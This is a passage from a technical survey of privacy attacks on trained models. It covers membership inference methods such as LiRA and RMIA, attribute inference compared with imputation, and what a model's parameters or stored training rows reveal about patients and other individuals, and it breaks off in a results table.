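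Fitting normal curves also lets the attacker estimate very low false positive rates. Counting how many of N reference models have a lower loss can't measure a rate below 1/N, so 256 models are too few for 0.1%. LiRA extrapolates from the fitted curve instead, but its estimates are only as accurate as the normal approximation.

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA and earlier attacks on the same models. One earlier attack, by Long and colleagues, gives confident predictions only for the most unusual 10% of rows. Accuracy here is measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

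| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Unusual rows only (Long) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Long's attack has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it recognises more members at a low false positive rate than Yeom's or Shokri's. Carlini and colleagues explain the difference with two hypothetical attacks. One always succeeds on a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously harms anyone.

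These results used 256 reference models, which would take about 26 hours to train one after another at six minutes each. To test a new row, an attacker must also train new models that include it. An "offline" version of the attack needs less computation because it uses only models trained without the row. It tests whether the target model's score is unusually high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues report that it recognised 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%, against 8.4% for the full attack. However, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri ran the published code and found the offline version much weaker than reported (*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, 2023).

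Jälkö and colleagues found a source of error in LiRA evaluations. Researchers usually train all the reference models on random halves of one dataset. The halves overlap, so the scores vary less than they would if each model had its own fresh data. By their approximation, sampling half of the dataset for each model halves the variance that comes from the choice of training rows. If all the variance in the two-row example came from that choice, the first row would seem to have an AUC of 0.84 instead of 0.76.

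Applying a single likelihood-ratio threshold to all rows gives each row a different false positive rate (FPR). In the two-row example, a threshold of 20 gives the first row an FPR of about 0.02% and the second about 0.3%. A reported FPR of 0.1% may therefore be an average over rows with very different rates.

### What the attacker knows

Ye and colleagues rank attacks by how much the attacker still doesn't know. All the attacks classify a row as a member when the model's loss on it is below a threshold, but they differ in what the threshold depends on. The table shows the share of 500 members that each attack identified on the Purchase-100 benchmark.

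| Attack | The threshold depends on | TPR at about 5% FPR | TPR at about 30% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the row's label | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| P | the target model | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| R | the row | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| D | the row and the target model | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| L | the row and all the other training rows | 81.6% | 96.8% |

Attack S is a version of Shokri's. Attack P uses no reference models. It measures the target model's losses on other rows from the population, and does as well as Attack S or slightly better. Attack R, which resembles offline LiRA, compares the target model with reference models on the same row. Attack D is meant to compensate for the attacker not knowing the training data. Its reference models are trained on new rows labelled by the target model, so they imitate the target model but were probably never trained on the row in question. The imitation is imperfect, which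 may be why Attack D does slightly worse than Attack R at the lower false positive rate.

Attack L is the idealised leave-one-out attack described earlier. Its lead over R means that an attacker who has only similar data misses most of what these models reveal about their rows.

### RMIA: fewer reference models

The robust membership inference attack, or RMIA, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues developed, combines the information that attacks P and R use. For a row x, the attacker divides the probability that the target model gives the recorded label by the average probability from the reference models. If the target model gives 0.97 and the reference models average 0.70, this ratio is about 1.39. The attacker then calculates the same ratio for many other rows z drawn from the population. RMIA's score for x is the share of these rows for which

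ratio(x) / ratio(z) ≥ γ,

where γ is a constant of at least 1. With γ = 1, a score of 0.99 means that x has a ratio at least as high as 99% of the comparison rows. Answering "member" at that score or above gives an expected false positive rate of about 1%.

LiRA estimates both an average and a spread from its reference models, and a spread estimated from two or three models is very unreliable. RMIA needs only the average for each row. It uses the comparison rows to determine what counts as a large ratio, which requires queries but no training.

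With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69 and offline LiRA reached 0.53. With four, RMIA reached 0.71 and full LiRA 0.67, although half of LiRA's models had been trained on the row being tested. With 254, both full attacks had an AUC of 0.72, but at an FPR of 0.01% RMIA recognised 4.3% of members and LiRA 3.4%. It is less clear which attack is better when there is enough computing power to train many reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez cite other work in which LiRA identified substantially more vulnerable rows than RMIA at an FPR of 0.1%, and conclude that with more than 128 reference models, newer attacks don't outperform LiRA.

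### When a positive answer is probably wrong

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, consider an attack that flags every member and 5% of non-members. Among 2,000 people of whom half are members, it flags 1,000 members and 50 non-members, so 95% of the people it flags are members. If only 1% are members, it flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so only 17% of the people it flags are members.

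The general rule is

odds of membership after a positive answer = odds before × TPR / FPR.

A positive answer is more likely right than wrong only if TPR/FPR is larger than the number of non-members per member. For the two rows with normal scores, an attacker who sets the FPR at 0.1% gets these chances that a positive answer is correct:

| Chance of membership before the test | Means one apart | Means four apart |
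|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 45% |

If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, a positive answer is probably wrong even for the second row, whose AUC is 0.998. A differentially private procedure with ε = 1 and δ = 0 keeps TPR/FPR below 2.72, so a positive answer can raise a 1% prior chance of membership to at most 2.7%.

Francis and Wagner complain that nearly all papers on membership inference test equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes positive answers look more reliable than they would usually be. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report true and false positive rates because the share of members is often unknown. Readers can use these rates to calculate how reliable a positive answer is for a given share of members, provided the paper reports the true positive rate at very low false positive rates. The right starting probability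 of membership also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows that a hospital trained a model on half of its patients, and that the target was a patient there, starts at 50%.

Real attackers also can't check their false positive rate on the target model. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore set LiRA's threshold using only reference models, aiming for a rate of 0.001%. On CIFAR-10 models with strong measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. LiRA's positive answers were right 91% of the time when 10% of the images were members and 67% of the time when 1% were. On models that overfitted more, the share of members had little effect on how often positive answers were right. The sets of rows LiRA flagged at such low false positive rates also changed considerably when the training was repeated, although the ranking of rows by likelihood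 ratio was more stable.

### When membership itself is sensitive

The harm from a correct answer depends on how the developer chose the rows. If a hospital trains a model to predict survival using only cancer patients, learning that someone's row was in the training data reveals that they had cancer. Membership in the case groups that Homer and colleagues studied was sensitive for the same reason. Even an unreliable answer can matter in such cases. Suppose the training data covers every cancer patient in a town where 1% of people have cancer. A positive answer for the first of the two rows raises the chance that the person has cancer from 1% to 16%, which could be enough for an insurer to ask questions. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that an attacker can still use moderately reliable answers to choose people to investigate further.

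Membership reveals much less when the rows come from a broad population. Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on Texas hospital records and concluded that membership inference could put health data at risk. Francis and Wagner object that those records were not selected for any disease, so membership shows only that a person had been in hospital. If half the people in a dataset have a disease, then based on membership alone, a person in it has a 50% chance of having the disease. If the attacker already knows the diagnosis, membership may reveal only where the person was treated or which study they joined. If a dataset covers everyone in a country, membership reveals nothing new to the attacker.

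Francis and Wagner report that the restrictions on genetic statistics were lifted after a 2016 workshop held by the NIH's genome institute judged the risk too small to justify them. As of 2018 the NIH knew of no attack on such data, but this is limited reassurance because, as Francis and Wagner acknowledge, an attack on published data leaves no online trace.

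## Attribute inference: filling in a missing value of a known person's row

An attacker who knows a patient's age, hospital and operation might use a model trained on the hospital's records to guess the patient's ethnicity. In attribute inference, a correct guess can come from patterns that hold across the population or from something the model retained about the patient's own row.

Suppose an attacker using the model guesses the missing value correctly 74% of the time for people in the training data and 70% of the time for comparable people outside it. The 4-point difference comes from training on the person's row. If the attacker could have guessed correctly 62% of the time without the model, then the model adds 12 points, 8 from population patterns the attacker didn't know and 4 from the row itself. Much of the disagreement about attribute inference is about whether to count all 12 points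 or only the 4 from the row.

Like the generalisation gap, the 4 points are an average, so they could hide a few badly exposed rows.

### Attribute advantage and its link to membership

Yeom and colleagues define attribute advantage as the difference between members and outsiders:

attribute advantage = Pr[correct guess, row from the training data] − Pr[correct guess, row from the population].

In the example it is 0.04. They considered comparing the attack with the best guess without the model, but objected that an attack could then score higher just because the model had learned a general trend. This cannot happen if the imputer knows the population perfectly, since the model's general trends would add nothing. Real imputers work from limited data, so the objection applies to most experiments.

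Two reductions, which turn one attack into another, connect attribute inference with membership inference. An attacker can test membership with an attribute attack by hiding a known value, running the attack, and answering "member" if the guess is correct. In the example, this test has a true positive rate of 74% and a false positive rate of 70%, so its membership advantage is also 0.04. Attribute advantage therefore can't exceed the advantage of the best membership test, and differential privacy limits both. This argument depends on the outsiders coming from the same population as the members.

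An attacker can also use a membership test to infer the missing value. The attacker picks one of the m possible values at random, inserts it into the row, and runs the test. If the result is "member", the attacker guesses that value. The attacker picks the true value with probability 1/m, so the attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by m. This assumes the attacker knows the rest of the row well enough to rebuild it.

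An attacker may gain an advantage this way without learning anything about the missing value. For example, if a membership test perfectly separates members from outsiders whichever yes-or-no value the attacker inserts, the attacker can only guess a member's value at random. The attack is right for half of the members and makes no guess for outsiders, so its advantage is 0.5. To learn the value, the attacker needs a test that responds differently when the value is wrong. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can raise the advantage by doing badly on outsiders, but they still count this as a privacy loss because it requires recognising members.

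### The warfarin study

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked linear regression models that predict the dose from a patient's genotype and background. Their attacker knows the background and the actual dose, tries each possible genotype in the model, and compares the predicted dose with the actual one. The final guess also accounts for how common each genotype is.

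The study measured how much the model improved on the best guess possible without it. The problem with this measure is that if genes affect the dose, any accurate dosing model lets an attacker work backwards from dose to genes, even for patients who took no part in the research. Yeom and colleagues, including Fredrikson, later adopted the comparison between members and outsiders for this reason.

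They also worked out when the attack reveals more about members. Suppose two genotypes are equally common and switching between them changes the predicted dose by τ. If the model's errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the attacker guesses correctly with probability Φ(τ/2σ). The table assumes σ is 1 for training patients and 2 for others.

| Effect of genotype on predicted dose (τ) | Correct, training patients | Correct, other patients | Attribute advantage |
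|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 77.3% | 0.16 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

In the last case, the attacker can determine almost everyone's genotype, but almost none of that success depends on the patient's own row.

Yeom and colleagues then ran the attack on decision trees trained on data from 4,819 warfarin patients. For both genes they tested, the attribute advantage grew as the trees overfitted more, but stayed below the membership advantage. Fredrikson's attack did worse than one that tries every genotype, keeps those that pass a membership test, and picks the most common of them. Overfitted dosing models can therefore leak something about the patients they were trained on, but the attack's overall accuracy does not measure how much.

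### How much does the model add to imputation?

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared attribute inference attacks with imputers that had no access to the model. They built two datasets. Texas-100X contains 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the task is to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 contains records for about 1.7 million people from 2019 US census data, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 rows from each dataset. The hospital model overfitted, with 61% accuracy on training rows and 46% on new ones. The census model barely overfitted, with 88% accuracy on training rows and 86% on new ones.

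The existing black-box attacks had unimpressive overall accuracy. About 72% of the hospital patients were not Hispanic, so always guessing "not Hispanic" was right about 72% of the time. The best black-box attack, which combined the model's confidence with an imputed probability, reached 74%. In three of four tests, three other attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

Overall accuracy can hide an attacker's ability to pick out a few people with confidence. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had each attack rank 10,000 training rows by how likely they were to have a sensitive value, and counted how many of the top 100 had it. The value was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data and Asian race in the census data. A random 100 rows would contain about 28 such people in the hospital data and about 6 in the census data.

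The imputer was a neural network trained on the complete rows of 5,000, 500 or 50 other people. The black-box attack inserts the sensitive value into a row and checks how confident the model is in the row's recorded label. The white-box attack finds the ten neurons whose activity best tracks the sensitive value, using rows where the attacker knows that value, and then reads those neurons for each target. The combined attacks in the table use a decision tree to merge the model's signal with the imputer's.

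| Correct among the top 100 | 5,000 known rows | 500 known rows | 50 known rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Hospital: black-box + imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Hospital: white-box alone | 49 | 52 | 47 |
| Hospital: white-box + imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 |
| Census: imputation | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Census: black-box + imputation | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| Census: white-box alone | 85 | 82 | 67 |
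| Census: white-box + imputation | 87 | 85 | 73 |

On its own, the black-box attack did no better than picking rows at random. White-box access didn't clearly help an attacker who knew 5,000 rows, but it helped a lot when the attacker knew fewer. The census imputer did worse with 500 rows than with 50, so the gap between it and the white-box attacks at 500 rows probably overstates how much the model helps. Even so, the white-box attacks with 500 rows scored far above the 55 that the imputer reached with 50.

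Some people seemed to be exposed only through the model. Jayaraman and Evans looked for hospital patients whose white-box score was above 0.9 even though the imputer, with 5,000 known rows, gave them less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic. There were about 76 such patients per run, and about 39 of them were Hispanic, so an attacker who flagged all 76 would be wrong about half the time. The census data had only about four such people per run, of whom three had the sensitive value.

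They then removed the 39 Hispanic patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of them still met both conditions, so for most of them the exposure did not depend on their own rows. The rows of the other 15 or so may have leaked, but some of the 39 would probably have stopped meeting the conditions even after retraining on the same data, because the model changes from run to run.

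Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 made little difference to the white-box attack. With 5,000 known rows, the attack found 49 Hispanic patients in the top 100 among members and 48 among outsiders, a difference of 0.01 in a comparison like Yeom's. With 50 known rows, it found 46 and imputation found 24, so access to the model helped it find 22 more. A small gap between members and outsiders is expected under differential privacy, so the retraining experiment is the main evidence that the attack on ordinary models relied on population patterns.

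### Attacks on high-risk groups

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, argue that attribute inference works much better on some groups than results for the whole dataset show. Their attacker needs only black-box access and no rows with known sensitive values. To guess whether people are married, the attacker queries the model about each person twice, once with "married" and once with "single", and compares the model's confidence in the person's recorded income class. Within each group, such as an occupation, the attacker fits one line to these pairs of confidence scores for high earners and another for low earners. A wide angle between the lines suggests that the model links marriage strongly to income in that group. The attacker then guesses only for the groups with the widest angles.

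The table shows accuracy on Adult, a census dataset, for an attack called LOMIA. LOMIA first finds the people for whom only one of the missing attribute's two possible values makes the model predict the recorded income. It then trains a second model on them to guess the value for everyone else. The ideal imputer has data that matches the training distribution, and the practical imputer has data that doesn't. Each method chooses its own target groups.

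| | Everyone | A tenth, chosen by occupation | A tenth, chosen by four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMIA | 70.6% | 81.7% | 86.8% |
| Ideal imputation | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Practical imputation | 65.1% | 65.2% | 68.7% |

In a sample of the Texas hospital data, the attack reached 100% on the 1% of patients it ranked as most vulnerable, compared with 78% for ideal imputation. But Kabir and colleagues had sampled the Texas and Census19 rows so that the correlation between the sensitive value and the output differed between groups, so those results show that the attack can find such groups but don't show how common they are. They did not adjust the Adult data this way.

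The targeted attack therefore outperforms realistic imputation, and sometimes ideal imputation. Neither comparison shows that the targeted people's own rows leaked. The attack targets groups in which marriage and income are correlated, and if that pattern holds throughout an occupation, guesses should also work for people in that occupation who were not in the training data. The pattern learned for a very small group could depend on a handful of training rows, so some leakage from those rows is possible. Measuring it would require running the same attack on people from the same groups who were not in the training data.

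### Changing a value and removing a row

An attacker may already know that a person was in the training data and want to learn whether their diagnosis was "yes" or "no". Unlike in membership inference, both possible models were trained on a row for that person, and the two rows differ only in the diagnosis.

In the four-row regression, including the row at x = 5 with y = 20 raises the slope from 2 to 3.79, while including it with y = 0 lowers it to 0.21. Changing y from 20 to 0 therefore moves the slope twice as far as removing the row would. If the true value is 10, the row lies exactly on the line, and removing it changes nothing. An attacker who knows everything except y can still tell from the slope that y is 10, so a row can expose one of its values even when removing it has no effect on the model.

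Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, examine what this means for differential privacy. Most software for private training calculates ε for adding or removing a row. By a general theorem, a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for adding or removing a row also satisfies it for replacing one row with another, with parameters of at most 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. Suppose δ = 0 and an attacker initially considers two diagnoses equally likely. A guarantee of ε = 1 for replacing a row would keep the attacker's belief in either diagnosis at or below 73%, but if ε = 1 is for adding or removing a row, the theorem only guarantees a limit of 88%.

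The doubling is a worst case that holds for any procedure, and a direct calculation for a particular training method can give a tighter limit. But replacing a row can still reveal more than removing one. DP-SGD limits each row's gradient to length C, so removing a row shifts the sum of the gradients in one step by at most C. Replacing it with a row whose gradient points the opposite way can shift the sum by 2C. Pradhan and colleagues designed pairs of rows to exploit this, and found more leakage than the add/remove guarantee would suggest, though no more than the replacement guarantee allowed.

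Labels are a special case because predicting them is the model's purpose. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of new people, an attacker who knows someone's inputs can usually recover their label whether or not that person was in the training data. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, call ignoring this baseline accuracy a common pitfall. They also say that labels are particularly vulnerable to memorization because they influence the loss most directly.

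In 2021, Malek and colleagues fixed the baseline by adding training rows with random yes-or-no labels. Nobody can impute these labels with more than 50% accuracy, but adding too many can damage the model. Kalemaj and colleagues leave the training data unchanged. For each training row, they toss a coin to decide whether to show the attacker the real label or one drawn from a second model's predictions for the same inputs, and the attacker has to say which it is. Someone who can only impute will be right half the time, since both labels are plausible, so a higher success rate suggests that the target model retained the real labels. The test fails if the attacker can tell the second model's labels from real ones for some other reason.

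These tests therefore compare different pairs of training sets:

| What the attacker wants to know | One possible training set | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Was the person in the data? | contains the row | lacks the row |
| Which of two values does the row have? | contains the row with one value | contains the row with the other |
| Is this the real label or an imputed one? | contains the real label | contains a label drawn from those plausible for the inputs |

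### Fisher information loss

In 2021, Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten proposed Fisher information loss as a measure of how precisely an attacker could estimate a numerical value, such as an income or a blood pressure. For a single value, it is the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible results respond to a small change in the unknown value.

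Suppose that a data holder adds normal noise with standard deviation s to the slope θ of the four-row regression and releases the result. The Fisher information about a row's label y is then

I(y) = (∂θ/∂y)² / s², where ∂θ/∂y = x / Σx².

The Cramér–Rao bound sets a minimum of 1/√I(y) on the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate of y, meaning one that is right on average whatever the true value. With s = 0.1, the minimum is 0.56 for the row at x = 5 and 2.8 for a row at x = 1, so the released slope reveals the first label about five times as precisely as the second. The bound applies even to an attacker who knows everything else in the data.

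An attacker who can impute the value will combine that estimate with the released slope, and the bound for unbiased estimates no longer applies. If imputation alone gives a normal estimate with a standard deviation of 1, the released slope reduces the standard deviation to 0.49 for the row at x = 5, but only to 0.94 for the row at x = 1. The reduction is what the release adds to what the attacker could already impute. Values in the same row can also leak by different amounts. If the attacker knows that y = 20 and is looking for x, the bound near x = 5 is 0.16.

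As s approaches zero, the Fisher information grows without limit and the bound falls to zero, which matches the earlier finding that an attacker can solve for a missing label exactly. The calculation requires noise whose distribution is known. An ordinary neural network's parameters vary with its random seed, but there is usually no formula for how their distribution depends on one training value. The measure describes small changes to a continuous value, so it doesn't directly apply to a yes-or-no diagnosis. It is also specific to one dataset and offers no guarantee for others.

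### Sensitive diagnoses in a clinical language model

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, to generate clinical notes, using 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient and checked whether the note it generated revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

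When the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. A patient's age, sex or clinic might suggest a diagnosis, so these figures alone don't show how much the model revealed about patients in the training data. The researchers ran the same test on patients whose notes were not in the training data, after matching the groups on age, sex and number of notes. The table gives the difference between the groups and the AUC it implies for patients outside the training data.

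| Prompt and diagnosis | AUC, training patients | AUC, other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit details: abortion | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Visit details: HIV | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Visit details: average of six diagnoses | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Demographics only: average of six diagnoses | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

About 70% of the success above guessing for abortion, and essentially all of it for HIV, depended on the patient's own notes. When the prompt contained only demographic details, it made no difference whether the patient had been in the training data. The dependence on the patient's own notes is much stronger evidence of leakage than the headline AUCs.

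The figures are still imprecise, because they include only generated notes that clearly affirmed or denied the diagnosis. This left 76 of 200 training patients for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. Only about a dozen patients in each of these groups did not have the diagnosis, so the false positive rate is very uncertain. When the model attributed an abortion or HIV to a training patient, it was right at least 98% of the time, but the test was designed so that about half of the patients had the diagnosis. In the training data, 7.7% of patients had had an abortion and 0.9% had HIV, and the rarer a diagnosis is, the larger the share of such attributions that are wrong. The HIV groups also differed noticeably in their ratio of men to women.

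The difference measures the combined effect of all of a patient's notes. Patients had 14 notes on average, and clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. Of the memorized passages that were clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. So removing a single note might have little effect, even if removing all of them would protect the patient.

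### Is population inference a privacy harm?

Jayaraman and Evans attribute to Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, the view that inference from population patterns is simply science. This view fits Dwork's example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study she may not have joined. Counting every such inference as a leak would also make a model seem less private whenever it became more accurate about people in general.

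On the opposing view, which Jayaraman and Evans trace to Graham Cormode, a model creates a privacy risk if it allows more accurate guesses about a person's private information, whether or not that person was in the training data. Someone who loses a job because an employer correctly inferred a diagnosis is no better off if the inference came from other people's records. Jayaraman and Evans accept that releasing a model adds no risk when the relevant patterns are already public. When they are not public, the model may supply patterns an attacker could not have obtained elsewhere. Kabir and colleagues likewise argue that attacks should be compared with practical imputation, since real attackers rarely have data that matches a private training set.

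The comparison between members and outsiders shows what a person risks by contributing a row, while the comparison with imputation shows what everyone risks when the developer releases the model. People can avoid the first risk by withholding their data, and developers can limit it with differential privacy. Neither measure prevents inference from population patterns, which a developer can reduce only by restricting access to the model or changing what it discloses.

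## What the parameters reveal beyond the model's answers

Hiding a model behind a query service protects its training rows only if the parameters reveal more than the answers do. In the four-row regression they don't, because a single query at x = 1 returns the slope, which is the only parameter. A network's millions of parameters are harder to recover from queries, and white-box access did help in the attribute attacks on hospital records. For membership inference, however, a theoretical result from 2019 suggested that white-box access could not help.

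### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, start from an assumption about how chance enters training. They assume that training produces parameters θ with probability

P(θ) ∝ exp(−total training loss of θ / T),

where T, the temperature, sets how random training is. Two sets of parameters with the same total loss are then equally probable.

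Adding a row z to the training data adds ℓ(θ, z), the model's loss on that row, to the total. This multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The likelihood ratio Λ for membership therefore satisfies

ln Λ(θ) = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T,

where τ(z) is roughly the usual loss on z among models trained without it. If τ is 1.2, the model's loss is 0.2 and T is 0.5, the model is e², or 7.4, times as probable if the row was in the training data. At T = 1 the factor is only 2.7, because more random training hides the row better.

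The parameters enter this formula only through the loss on z, so an attacker who can query that loss gains nothing from seeing them. An attacker who doesn't know the other rows has to average over what those rows could be, but computing that average also requires only losses.

Experiments in the same paper confirm that the loss is a strong signal of membership. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with equal numbers of members and non-members, a single loss threshold classified 77.1% of images correctly, and setting a separate threshold for each image raised this to 77.6%. Shokri's shadow models had reached 73.9%. Against large networks trained on half of ImageNet's 1.2 million images, a single threshold was right about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 68% when training used heavy cropping and flipping.

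Only one of their tests used the parameters. The target was a logistic regression that separated images of trucks from images of boats. The attacker trained another model without the row, then checked whether the target's parameters differed from that model's in the direction the row would have pushed them. On the smallest dataset, of 400 images, this attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. This gap is consistent with the theorem, because the best loss test uses a different threshold for each row. The attack does not carry over to neural networks, since two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters.

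The theorem has influenced later research. Ye and colleagues used a similar approximation when they based attacks S to L entirely on the loss. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, on the grounds that the best attack depends mainly on the loss.

### Why stochastic gradient descent breaks the argument

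In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object that the assumed distribution fits a training method that takes ever smaller steps and adds carefully chosen random noise to each, rather than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps taking sizable steps, and its randomness comes from which rows fall into each batch. That randomness is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

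Under the 2019 assumption, the final parameters vary little in steep directions and a lot in flat ones. Suri and colleagues' formulas imply that with small steps and little regularisation, the extra noise in steep directions makes the parameters vary about equally in all directions.

A model with two weights shows why this matters. On a row whose inputs are both 1, the model's answer is w₁ + w₂. If the loss on the other rows curves 100 times as steeply in w₁ as in w₂, and including this row raises w₂ by 1, then it raises w₁ by only about 0.01. The last two columns give the distance between the average results with and without the row, in standard deviations.

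| | Random variation in w₁ | Random variation in w₂ | Distance seen in the weights | Distance seen in the answer on the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 assumption | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In the second case, the answer mixes the informative weight with one that is almost pure noise. The best attack on the weights has an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the best attack on the answer. An attacker could recover both weights of this small model with two other queries, so the example shows only that the loss on the row is not enough for the best attack. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the best possible white-box attack would outperform the best possible black-box one.

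The inverse Hessian attack (IHA) tests whether the released parameters are closer to those that minimize the loss with the row included or to those that minimize it with the row left out. It estimates both distances from gradients and the curvature of the loss, so it needs no reference models. Its developers compared it with a single loss threshold and with LiRA using 127 reference models.

| | Loss threshold | LiRA | IHA |
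|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100: AUC | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Purchase-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.0% | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| FashionMNIST: AUC | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| FashionMNIST: TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| MNIST, odd or even: AUC | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| MNIST, odd or even: TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Besides the parameters, IHA has the advantage of using every other training row. To separate the two advantages, Suri and colleagues ran Attack L, which also uses the other rows but gets only losses from the model. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, Attack L had an AUC of 0.74 and IHA had 0.79. This supports their view that the parameters matter, but LiRA reached 0.77 without access to the other rows, so Attack L probably didn't make the best use of them.

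The attack also depends heavily on knowing all the other training rows. With all of them, it recognised 19% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. With 90% of them it recognised 4.2%, and with 80% only 1.6%, which is below LiRA's rate on the same kind of model. Computing the curvature takes a lot of computation for large networks, and the result is sensitive to a numerical setting that has to suit the network. The theory also assumes that removing the row leaves the curvature unchanged, which Suri and colleagues expect to be false for outliers. IHA is therefore more useful to a developer checking a model than to an outsider.

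For such a developer, IHA may find rows that other tests miss. At a false positive rate of about 30%, LiRA correctly classified 65% of 500 members and IHA 64%, but their results matched on only 44% of the 500. If the two attacks' results had been independent, they would have matched on about 54%.

### Models that contain their rows

Some saved models contain their training rows. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by finding the most similar rows in its training data, so it has to store all of that data, and anyone who obtains the model file also obtains the training table. Black-box access also reveals training labels if the classifier uses only the single nearest row, because a query with a training row's inputs returns that row's recorded label, unless another row has identical inputs.

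A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and it stores only the training rows that determine that boundary, called support vectors. Suppose a blood marker is 2 and 4 in two healthy patients and 8 and 15 in two sick ones. The support vectors are the rows at 4 and 8, and the boundary is halfway between them, at 6. Removing the patient at 15 would not move the boundary, but removing the patient at 8 would move it to 9.5. An attacker who knows the boundary and the healthy patients' values can work out the 8, as with the fifth salary in the earlier example.

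With many inputs and a curved boundary, the usual form of an SVM's score for a new case x is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where the sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the class, αᵢ is a weight, b is a constant and K measures similarity. Computing the score requires the support vectors themselves, so the file normally contains those patients' rows in full. A linear SVM can combine them into one list of weights and discard them. Sablayrolles and colleagues trace the first discussions of privacy in trained classifiers to SVMs.

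A decision tree divides the data by repeated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is older than 61.5. If the tree grows until each final group, or leaf, contains one row, the questions leading to a leaf limit that row's values to narrow ranges, and the leaf stores the row's label. The saved file may also record how many training rows reached each leaf, so a reader can see which leaves describe a single person. Requiring at least 50 rows per leaf removes most of this detail.

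### Tables supplied at prediction time

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks that developers pretrain on millions of simulated tables. A hospital can give one its own table of labelled rows, called the context, along with new patients to classify. The network predicts the new patients' labels without changing its parameters. The parameters therefore hold nothing about the hospital's patients, but the running system has to keep the context rows, or unprotected representations of them, to answer queries.

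In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers alone reveal about the context. They drew 4,000 random contexts of 507 rows each from 1,014 clinical records in the Maternal Health Risk dataset, with every row in exactly 2,000 contexts. They then ran LiRA on each row, using the method of Jälkö and colleagues to correct for the overlap between contexts.

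They also tested their own model, PrivTab. It limits how much each context row can contribute to a summary, adds noise, and makes all its predictions from the summary. For a parameter μ, it guarantees that replacing one row is no easier to detect than a shift of μ standard deviations in a normally distributed score. This caps the AUC at Φ(μ/√2).

| | AUC, rows pooled | AUC, average row | AUC, 95th-percentile row | Highest AUC the guarantee allows |
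|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v3 | 0.752 | 0.686 | 0.864 | no limit |
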